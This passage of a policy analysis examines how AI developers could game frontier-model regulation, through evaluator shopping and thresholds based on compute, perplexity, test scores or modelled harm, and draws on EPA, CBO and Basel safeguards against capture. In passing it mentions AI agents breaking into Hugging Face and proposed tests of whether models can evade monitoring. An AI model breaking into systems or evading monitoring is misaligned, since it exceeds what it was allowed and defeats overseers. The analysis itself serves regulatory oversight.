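A developer can shop for a lenient method if it chooses its own evaluator and the evaluators use different methods. Suppose five evaluators are available, and each one's method has a 20% chance of passing a particular dangerous model. If an agency assigns the evaluator, the model has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer can work out in advance how each method would treat its model, the chance that at least one of the five would pass it is 67%. (This assumes that the methods are unrelated. In practice they would overlap, so the advantage would be smaller.)

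California's SB 813 bars a designated evaluator from accepting a fee that depends on the result, but it does not stop a developer from hiring the evaluator whose method suits it best. Evaluators must also give the state yearly summaries of their methods. If these become public, they will help both critics and developers comparing evaluators. Developers do not have to hire an evaluator, but SB 813 gives them a reason to seek a favourable audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence. The developer could show it to the jury, although it would not decide the case.

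The accord gives developers even more freedom. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

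Illinois also lets the developer choose its auditor, and "generally accepted" standards leave the auditor much discretion while the profession is still new. The duty to disclose methods and conflicts to state officials should discourage the most obvious attempts to pick a lenient auditor. The federal draft would limit the choice to licensed evaluators under common standards of practice, though a developer could still look for the most lenient one. Paying evaluators from a pooled fund, as Anthropic suggests, would remove the concern about fees, but evaluators might still go easy on a developer in order to be chosen again.

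Only the clearinghouse takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Its weak point is that the fee is opt-in, so a company that disliked the arrangement might stay out. Assignment can also produce poor matches, because an evaluator who is excellent at testing for hacking risks may be useless at testing for pathogen risks, and the developer may know better than an official which evaluators are good at what. A regulator could let developers choose from a list and still require every evaluator on it to run some of the same tests.

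### The dispute over the evaluators

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, says evaluators have told her they "have to be careful" so that companies will let them back in, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters article. Her account is second-hand and names nobody, but evaluators do have an incentive to be careful, because they need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model and often need its money too. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the present arrangement unsustainable.

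*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics have singled out people at METR, a nonprofit evaluator, for those ties and for links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophes. METR investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The spouse of one of its lead investigators, Paul Christiano, later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR.

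METR replies that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier laboratory are well suited to evaluating its models. These answers address only part of the complaint, because METR still needs the companies' permission and Christiano's appointment could have been under discussion during the investigation. But nobody in Curi's account cites an example of METR softening a finding.

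The two objections also imply opposite errors. An evaluator who depends on developers would be tempted to understate a danger, while one committed to preventing an AI catastrophe might overstate it. A critic who raises both objections should say whether a particular assessment understated or overstated the danger and what in the method caused the error, such as a test that counted harmless answers as dangerous. Without that, the ties are a reason to check METR's work, just as the later jobs are a reason to check the Carnegie report. Critics have interests too, since some would prefer that companies police themselves and others could sell evaluations. The head of AI at Booz Allen, a contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients, told Axios that existing evaluations focus too much on performance and too little on flaws such as how often a model creates security holes.

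Some campaigners for outside auditing also stand to gain from it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. Its contributors include people at the AI Underwriting Company and UL Solutions, which would gain customers if the law required audits. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, prefers a lighter commitment. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment as a complement to internal work "where appropriate", the same qualification that the final EU code dropped.

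### Why access is not enough

In September several companies promised outside evaluators access to their operations. An evaluator with access may still learn very little, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). If a company lets an evaluator watch 20 sessions with a new agent, an agent that misbehaves in one session out of ten has a 12% chance of showing no problems. To have a 95% chance of catching an agent that misbehaves in one session out of 100, the evaluator would need to watch about 300 sessions.

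Evaluators also need to know whether the sessions they observe represent the product that customers get. If the company added safeguards for the evaluation or chose which sessions to show, even 300 sessions without a problem would be weak evidence about that product. Outside evaluators often cannot check this themselves. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that auditing takes data and computing power that private companies largely control. To protect against a lenient assessment, an access agreement would therefore have to fix the number of trials, the version of the model and the evaluator's freedom to publish, all method choices that the developer now negotiates.

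### Who tests models for the federal government

The federal government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, which is part of NIST in the Commerce Department. CAISI relies on developers' consent to test their models. The consultancy EY reports that on May 5, 2026, the administration announced voluntary agreements under which several leading developers would give CAISI access to models before release. The June executive order then set up a wider voluntary framework for vetting the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to Newsday (2026).

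A tester that depends on consent has much the same problem as a private evaluator, since a developer that dislikes the test can decline the next one. The federal government has more ways to pressure developers to agree, but that pressure is not based on a published method. The administration briefed selected companies on the framework in August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company that was not briefed could struggle to decide whether to take part. The Great American AI Act would establish CAISI in statute and have it license the private evaluators, whose findings it could refer to the attorney general.

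PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the federal review of a model was shortened from 90 days in a May draft to 30 in the final order. The article quotes a consultant, Craig McDonogh, who attributes the delay in signing to industry pushback, including from the investor and former White House adviser David Sacks. EY says that both White House officials and industry had raised concerns about innovation. Trump said that a similar policy could dull America's technological edge, so the shorter review may have been a political choice he would have made without industry pressure.

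The cut from 90 days to 30 affects which methods CAISI can use, regardless of who asked for it. A six-week trial comparing volunteers with and without the model's help would have fitted into 90 days. With only 30, CAISI would have to rely on faster tests, such as question sets that a computer can mark overnight, or ask the developer to wait.

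## What an AI rule should measure: compute, test scores or modelled harm

Nobody can observe the risk from an AI model directly, so the choice of what to measure attracts lobbying. A rule has to use either a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the risk, or an estimate of the harm itself. Four candidates are training computation, the model's skill at predicting text (its perplexity), its scores on tests, and the harm that a risk model predicts. The choice is also partly practical, because thirty days is plenty of time to check how much computation a developer used to train a model but too little to study all the ways the model could cause a disaster.

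| Quantity | When a developer knows it | Who gains most from the choice | How to escape a limit on it without making the model safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Developers with efficient methods | Train more efficiently; do more of the computation at the time of use |
| Perplexity | During the first stage of training | Developers that are good at the later stages | Make the figure look worse, for example by splitting the text into longer pieces; add ability in the later stages, which do not affect it |
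| Test scores | After training | Whoever controls the set-up | Use poor prompts, few tools or little time |
| Modelled harm | After tests and expert estimates | Whoever supplies the estimates | Shade each estimate a little; leave out a scenario |

### Training compute

A developer can estimate training compute in advance, commonly by multiplying six by the number of weights in the model and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million.

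The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, while the American state laws set their threshold at 10^26. The European threshold is less rigid, because a provider can argue that its model is an exception and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. The AI Act's introduction also counts the computation a developer spends on generating artificial training data, while California's SB 53 does not mention such data.

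The American threshold misses many advanced models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed on December 4 that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models are therefore not frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic did not have to publish a catastrophic risk assessment when it released them, and its legally required framework does not have to cover them, although it can choose to do both. The company is still a frontier developer if it has trained at least one model above the threshold. New York and Illinois count compute the same way and will have the same gap. The EU's lower threshold probably catches more of these models, but the disclosure doesn't show how many.

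The gap would be smaller if Anthropic's figure left out reinforcement learning, which California's SB 53 counts. But *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that the company has clarified that the figure includes later training. Vladimir Nesov replies that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to exceed 10^26. If they do, the law covers Anthropic's strongest models but not the ones just behind them.

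Better algorithms let a developer reduce compute without making a model safer. Nesov guesses that one of Anthropic's strongest models may have needed 3 × 10^26 operations, and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. If so, a developer could build an equally capable model with about 10^26 operations, and any further improvement would take it below the threshold. A developer can also train a large model for its own use and have it write training data for a smaller one. Customers would then get the smaller model, which might not be a frontier model even though the large one still is.

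Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on advanced AI are largely based on the assumption that progress comes from scaling up pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Companies, however, were turning to "reasoning" at the time of use. A model given an hour instead of a minute may solve much harder problems, but none of the extra computation counts as training.

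The threshold's level also determines who must comply. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company saw 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point and has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House adviser, objects that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers and favour well-funded laboratories (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). In an October post, he predicted that a bill written by Anthropic would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

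Both men have an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic can afford to comply more easily than a start-up can and Sacks is a technology investor. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes it trains models more efficiently. Outsiders cannot check this while developers keep their figures secret. Sacks's objection depends on whether the rule also has a revenue test. If it kept SB 53's floor of $500 million, a start-up with less revenue than that would not have to write a framework, even if it spent $14 million on a training run. Sacks also says the leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, whereas most of this year's Claude models use less than ten times the threshold.

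### Perplexity

Perplexity captures some of the progress that compute misses, because a better pretraining method lowers it even if the number of operations stays the same. To measure it, a developer runs the model on text it did not see in training, and at each point the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that came next. If those probabilities were 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their geometric mean would be 0.354 and the perplexity would be 2.83, which means the model did about as well as someone guessing among 2.83 equally likely options. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.04 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

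On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use this measure for shared safety standards. Pachocki published the company's own figures, which *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) summarises. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

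Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed with an essay on November 30 calling for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. It names no outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). OpenAI measures its loss on private code that it keeps out of training, and each laboratory would score itself on its own code.

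In his reply on December 4, Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his main evidence compares OpenAI's figures with scores on Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
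| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models differ mainly in their reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and so leaves the loss unchanged. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan also warns that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. For example, loss per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Two models that predict the same passage equally well might each have a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens, its loss is 0.8 per token. If the other uses 200 longer tokens, its loss is 1.0. A rule that stopped models with a loss below 0.9 per token would stop only the first. A regulator could solve this problem by dividing the total by the number of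 characters, but the training data affects the score too, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out. To compare laboratories, the regulator would also need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

Finally, he objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic also replied that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

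Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives some evidence from outside both companies on how much a perplexity limit would slow progress. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as for the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held at the leading laboratories, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the same would hold there, and the slowdown could be smaller if a limit made companies move their best researchers to the later stages.

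OpenAI and Anthropic both have an interest in the answer. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining, so the limit would leave open a route that OpenAI knows well. Anthropic is a rival and prefers measures that it already collects. But OpenAI also gave competitors useful information by publishing its curve, and Anthropic's interest doesn't change the fact that GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss. The capability score is the weaker part of Kaplan's evidence because Anthropic calculated it in-house, though Ivanov's result makes the general pattern more believable.

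Kaplan would add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. External auditors working inside the laboratories would check the figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes reporting how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. These measures are closer to the dangers that worry both companies, but they require far more judgement than counting operations does. For instance, the result can depend on who decides what counts as AI doing research, even if nothing in the laboratory changes.

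### Test scores

A test of the finished model reflects the later stages of training, but its result also depends on the set-up. ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, requires a model to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), from the same blog, reports that ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the 100% score. The blog's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up.

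If a rule applied to every model that scored above 75% and did not mention the set-up, nobody could tell whether it covered Astra. With the standard set-up, the rule would cover Anthropic's model and not OpenAI's. If OpenAI could choose the set-up, it could truthfully advertise 100% to customers and report 70.3% to the regulator. ARC-AGI-3 does not test for danger, but a test of hacking skill would raise the same problem.

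A standard test set-up is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same tools and instructions. A set-up adapted to each model is often more useful for estimating danger, since a determined attacker will also look for the tools that suit a model best. However, an adapted set-up can overstate the danger if somebody has built part of the solution into the tools. A rule could require both results, but it would have to specify the prompts, the tools, the time and computation allowed, the number of attempts, and whether the model's safeguards are on. Otherwise a developer that wants a low score can make little effort to find a good set-up.

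Test scores also depend on the test environment and the grading. El Filali and Bedar describe tests of AI agents in which the instructions omit a file location that the grading program expects, so a capable agent fails unless it guesses the location. Developers also use other AI models to grade written answers, and the grader's biases then affect the score. Developers would probably report the test faults that make a model look dangerous and keep quiet about the rest, as Barr fears banks would do with faults in the Federal Reserve's models.

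Test thresholds go out of date quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Eight months later, two companies' models scored above 70% on the standard set-up. A legislature that had written a 50% threshold into law that spring might have expected it to last for years. El Filali and Bedar report advice to start with tests on which the best models score between 0.1% and 10%. Such tests stay useful for longer, but this does not show which score is dangerous.

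### Modelled harm

A high score on a hacking test does not show how many attacks will follow or how much damage they will do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people at SaferAI, therefore treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model, which describes each step from a hazard to a harm and estimates how likely and severe the outcome would be.

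A simple risk model for an attack on a power company could have five steps:

1. A criminal group tries to use an AI model for the attack within a year.
2. It gets past the model's safeguards.
3. It breaks into the company's network.
4. It reaches the systems that control the power supply.
5. The defenders fail to stop it before it does serious damage.

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If all five are 0.5, the chance of serious damage is their product, 3.1%. If all five are 0.4, it is 1.0%. Few experts could say with confidence whether a particular step has a probability of 0.4 or 0.5, yet that choice, made for all five steps, changes the result threefold. Small differences compound, as they do with a discount rate, and a more detailed model can be even more sensitive. With ten steps, lowering each probability from 0.5 to 0.4 would reduce the result more than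 ninefold.

The steps may also depend on each other. Suppose an attack has five steps, and half of the possible attackers are experts with a 0.8 chance of success at each step, while the other half are novices with a 0.2 chance. Taken separately, each step has an average success rate of 0.5, and a model that multiplied these averages would give a 3.1% chance of completing the attack. But the experts would complete all five steps about 33% of the time and the novices almost never, so the true average is about 16%. Touzet and colleagues criticise published estimates for paying too little attention to this kind of dependence.

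Under their proposal, policymakers would decide in advance how much risk is tolerable, developers would build the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with the threshold. This separates the political choice from the technical work more clearly than most AI rules do. But the developer would still make the estimates that determine whether it can sell its product, and German banks understated their risks when their own models determined how much capital they needed. With a threshold of 2%, a developer could pass by lowering every estimate from 0.5 to 0.4, and an auditor would struggle to prove any one of the changes wrong. A campaigner could just as easily defend 0.6, which gives 7.8%. SaferAI also has an interest, because it specialises in this work and demand would grow if the law required it.

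Congress may soon consider a harm threshold. The bill that Anthropic drafted would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). To apply such a rule, somebody has to decide how likely the harm must be before it counts as a threat. An official might act on a 3.1% chance and ignore a 1.0% chance, so the outcome could depend entirely on who estimated the probabilities of the five steps.

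Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts to list the field's unresolved problems in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Two of them, Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, also worked on the SaferAI proposal. They found no agreement on what the state of the art is, although the EU's code of practice requires companies to use it. Their open questions include validation, scenario coverage and expert estimates.

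Risk estimates are hard to validate because catastrophes are rare. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 90% if the true risk is 1% a year, and 74% if it is 3%, so a quiet decade would do little to show which estimate was right. Testers can check some of the steps leading to harm, for example by measuring how often skilled people get past a model's safeguards, but they also need to know how well laboratory results predict what real attackers achieve.

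A risk model leaves out any route to harm that nobody thought of. If three separate routes each have a 1% chance of causing harm, a model that includes only one understates the total risk by about two-thirds. Engineers can list most of the ways a nuclear reactor might fail, but Jackson and colleagues argue that this isn't possible for general-purpose AI, which people use in open-ended settings. They describe one partial remedy, a framework by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues that works through an AI model's capabilities, knowledge, access to tools and the areas it could affect, instead of starting from a few familiar scenarios.

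Many steps have no data, so experts supply the numbers. Jackson and colleagues note how hard it is to get well-calibrated estimates from them. An expert is well calibrated if events they call 40% likely happen about 40% of the time. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured methods that take calibration into account. For instance, an assessor could ask the experts questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. This makes it harder for a developer to pick experts who say what it wants to hear. This approach is less useful for events that have never happened, because an expert who estimates ordinary cyberattacks well may estimate unprecedented ones poorly.

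Despite these weaknesses, a written risk model gives critics specific claims to dispute. The EU's code lets a company describe a risk as "low". If the company had to publish its five probabilities, an outside security researcher could use evidence from real break-ins to argue that 0.4 is too small for the third step.

### Combining the measures

McCandlish wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI speeds up research, as well as compute. If a rule uses several measures, whether a model must exceed all the thresholds or only one matters as much as where the thresholds are set. Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of getting its model below each of three thresholds without making it safer, and these chances are independent. If the rule covers only models that exceed all three, the developer escapes it 87.5% of the time. If exceeding one is enough, the developer escapes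 12.5% of the time. SB 53's framework duty applies only to developers that meet both its compute and revenue conditions.

Covering every model that exceeds any one threshold would also burden more harmless models. A staged rule could limit that burden by putting models trained with more than 10^25 operations through a fixed set of tests and requiring a full risk model only for those with worrying results. This would bring back part of the weakness of relying on compute, because a dangerous model with efficient training could stay below 10^25 and avoid the tests. To prevent that, a regulator would need the power to apply the rule to a model below the threshold, as the Commission can under the AI Act.

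## Safeguards against capture and their record

People write, run and revise the measurement method behind any AI rule, and interested parties can pressure them at every stage. Legislators and regulators have tried many safeguards against this. Most worked partly, and interested parties shifted their pressure to whatever the law had left open.

### Independent advisers

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may be the closest American precedent for an AI regulator. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) ranked federal agencies on measures such as expertise and use of risk assessment, and EPA came first. Panels of outside scientists advise the agency. The seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee reviews the national limits on pollutants such as soot and ozone, and the larger Science Advisory Board advises on most of the agency's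 other science.

*Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sets out the panels' legal position. If EPA proposes an air-quality limit that differs in an important way from the clean air committee's advice, it must explain why. Federal law also requires the panels to have balanced membership, meet in public and keep minutes. But the agency's head can dismiss members at will. Membership matters because courts give the committee's recommendations heavy weight, according to the law firm Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026).

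In October 2017 EPA's head, Scott Pruitt, barred anyone with a current EPA research grant from serving on the agency's panels. Under the earlier policy, grant holders could serve if they kept out of discussions about their own grants. Pruitt argued that a scientist who depends on the agency for money might not give it independent advice. Critics raise the same concern about AI evaluators whom developers pay. Pruitt's ban did not apply to scientists who worked for companies that EPA regulates, and it exempted state, tribal and local agencies that received grants.

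GAO's *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019) found that the share of academics on the Science Advisory Board fell from 77% to 50% in the 15 months after January 2017. The share had barely changed after the new president took office in 2009. EPA replied that it had reduced the share deliberately because 77% was too much for one group, which is a defensible view of balance. Its record-keeping is harder to defend, because the files for 20 appointments to the two panels lacked the staff's written reasons for recommending those people, and EPA rejected GAO's advice to record such reasons in future.

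Courts overturned the ban in 2020, after it had shaped appointments for two and a half years. A New York court struck it down six days before the D.C. Circuit ruled, but did not require EPA to reopen the membership of any panel, according to National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out*. The D.C. Circuit held that EPA had not given a reasoned explanation for the ban, because EPA never mentioned that it and the government's ethics office had both concluded that grant holders could serve. The court also made clear that EPA could exclude the same people again if it explained why.

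Later administrations simply dismissed everyone. President Biden's EPA head, Michael Regan, removed all members of both panels in March 2021. Climate Litigation Database's *Young v. EPA* covers the lawsuit that followed. The complaint accused Regan of packing the panels with academics who held large EPA grants and choosing nobody from the regulated industries. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit ordered the case dismissed because the two scientists who brought it could not show that EPA had injured them by passing them over.

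The Trump administration emptied both panels again in January 2025 (Michigan Public, 2025), and EPA said it was reversing politicisation under Biden. *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026) reported that the new clean air committee, named in March 2026, includes none of the academic researchers who usually fill most of its seats. The members listed in EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory* (2026) include employees of the steelmaker Nucor and of Orion Engineered Carbons, as well as Tony Cox, the chair, and Stanley Young, the two scientists who had sued over the 2021 panels.

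The evidence that the administration has handed its science to industry is weaker for the Science Advisory Board than for the other panel. Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026) counts 21 academics and five people from industry among the board's 37 new members. The academic share, 57%, is larger than in 2018.

The requirement to give reasons did defeat a badly explained rule, though slowly, but nothing stopped an incoming administration from replacing the whole panel. Pesticide law has a better safeguard. The EPA administrator must choose the pesticide panel's seven members from 12 nominees, six named by the National Institutes of Health and six by the National Science Foundation. The administrator can therefore reject five nominees but cannot appoint anyone who is not on the list.

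An AI rule could combine such a list with fixed, staggered terms. If nine advisers served nine-year terms and one term ended each year, a president could normally replace only four of them in four years. The law would also have to bar dismissal without a stated cause. American courts have weakened that protection for officials who exercise executive power, but it may be more secure for a panel that only gives advice.

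### An independent forecasting office

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has kept its independence better than EPA's panels have. It estimates what bills would cost, using a baseline set by two budget laws. These laws generally require CBO to assume that a temporary tax cut will expire on schedule. Many of the tax cuts Congress passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of 2025, so extending them counted as a cost.

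In 2025, Republican senators wanted the One Big Beautiful Bill Act measured against a different baseline from CBO's usual one. Lindsey Graham, the Budget Committee's chairman, adopted a baseline that assumed 26 provisions of the 2017 tax law would continue even without the bill. CBO (2025) estimated the bill's effect against that baseline at Republicans' request, but it also published estimates against its usual baseline. Those estimates appear in Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) and in CBO's letter to a Democratic senator, *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025).

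| Effect on deficits, 2025–2034 | CBO's usual baseline | Senate's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tax section of the Senate bill | Adds nearly $3.5 trillion | Cuts $0.3 trillion |
| Whole Senate bill | Adds nearly $3.3 trillion | Cuts $508 billion |

The law as enacted adds $3.4 trillion on the usual baseline, according to CBO (2025).

The choice of baseline had legal consequences. The Senate can pass a budget bill of this kind with a simple majority, but a senator can object if part of it raises deficits after the period the budget plan covers, and it takes 60 votes to set the objection aside. The tax section raised deficits after 2034 on CBO's usual baseline but not on Graham's. The presiding officer announced that the chair must rely on the Budget Committee's figures, according to The Hill's *Graham claims sole authority to decide if GOP megabill complies*. The Senate Periodical Press Gallery's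 *Monday, June 30th, 2025* (2025) records that senators voted 53 to 47 to uphold a ruling that the bill complied.

A spokesperson for Graham's committee told Deseret News (2025) that the Congressional Budget Act gives the chairman authority to set the baseline, so he did not need to consult the Senate's parliamentarian. Graham's defenders also point out that most taxpayers would see no change in their bills, and that CBO already assumes many expiring spending programmes will continue.

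Congress had used the expiry dates to make the 2017 tax law look cheaper. Suppose it passes a tax cut worth $100 billion a year for one year only, and records a cost of $100 billion. A year later it makes the cut permanent and records a cost of zero, because the cut is now existing policy. After ten years the government has given up $1 trillion, but official estimates have shown only $100 billion.

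This was an open political choice by an elected majority, so it is a poor example of capture, but it does test the safeguard. CBO did not change its usual estimate, and a gap of about $3.8 trillion was public within two days, but CBO had no power to make the Senate use its figure. Objections came from both parties. *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1* (Schweikert, 2025), proposed by an Arizona Republican in the House, would have required estimates on CBO's usual baseline. The House passed the Senate's text without it.

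A protected office for AI risk estimates would therefore need a statute that names the baseline and makes the office's figure the one that triggers a legal duty. Officials who preferred another baseline could still publish a second figure alongside it. A later legislature could change the statute, but no agency or committee chairman could do so alone.

### A floor under companies' own models

A regulator can also let a company use its own model but limit how much the company gains from it. In December 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on such a limit for banks, called the output floor. A bank that uses its own models must also calculate its risk-weighted assets by the Committee's standard method, and the figure used to set its capital requirement cannot be lower than 72.5% of the standard result.

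Suppose a bank's only assets are €100 million of loans to companies without a credit rating. The standard method gives these loans a risk weight of 100%, and the bank's own model gives 40%.

| Rule | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's own model, no floor | €40 million | €3.2 million |
| Full output floor | €72.5 million | €5.8 million |
| EU rules in 2026 | €40 million (the floor is only €35.8 million) | €3.2 million |
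| EU rules from 2030 to 2032 | €47.1 million | €3.8 million |

The European rows are lower for two reasons. The EU is phasing the floor in, from 50% in 2025 to 55% in 2026 and 72.5% in 2030. Until the end of 2032, it also lets banks use a standard weight of 65% for unrated companies if the bank estimates their chance of default at 0.5% or less. European banks had a fair argument for this relief. Few European companies have ratings, and a 100% weight treats sound unrated companies like weak ones, which was the flaw in the first Basel accord. But the relief makes the backstop depend on the bank estimates it was meant to check, and German banks had understated defaults most for the companies they rated safest.

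The Committee first planned for the floor to start in 2022 and reach its full level in 2027, then postponed both dates by a year during the pandemic. In January 2025 Britain delayed its version until January 2027 because it was unclear when the United States would act. American law has set a stricter floor since 2010, requiring the largest banks to meet the general capital requirement even if their own models produce a lower one.

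The 72.5% figure remains in European law, but it matters less while the phase-in and the lower weights last. A backstop can also be too low. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac always had to meet a simple capital ratio that was stricter than their stress test, and they still ran out of capital.

For AI, the equivalent would be precautions that a developer must take whenever a model scores above a fixed threshold on a common test, even if the developer's own risk estimate is low. Someone other than the developer would have to run the test. Relief from the precautions should not depend on the developer's estimate, because the precautions are there in case that estimate is wrong.

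### Revising a method without reopening it to pressure

A backstop or a test score goes out of date, as the frozen mortgage model did. The method for setting the American limit on soot has the opposite problem, because each new administration can reopen it. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its air-quality limits every five years. In December 2020, after a review by a committee led by Tony Cox, EPA left the soot limits unchanged. In June 2021, a week before naming new committee members, the agency's new leaders announced that they would reconsider that decision. In 2024 they cut the annual limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre.

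The stricter limit may well be right, because evidence of harm at low levels had grown. But if an administration can restart a review with advisers it chooses, the losing side has good reason to wait for the next election and do the same.

One way to limit capture is to treat new data differently from a new method. Refitting the same equations to recent data should happen automatically, on dates fixed in advance. A change in the equations, the scope or the threshold should require a public proposal, advice from the panel and written reasons.

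The rule could also force a review when the method visibly fails, for example when actual losses are twice the predicted losses for two quarters in a row. This would have helped only a little with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, because their model's errors stayed fairly small until 2006 and would probably not have triggered a review before 2007. An AI rule could use earlier signs, such as a serious incident of a kind the risk model left out, or a test that no longer separates the best AI models because they score above 90%.

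If only the regulator can start a review, a company that likes an outdated method has to dissuade just one official from reviewing it. The advisory panel should have the same power, and outsiders should be able to petition for a review and get a reasoned answer within, say, 90 days. Because companies would also use this right, the regulator would have to run the old and new methods on the same data and publish both results, as a congressman once asked the mortgage regulator to do. A new method should apply only to assessments that start after its adoption, so that nobody can change the test for a model already under review.

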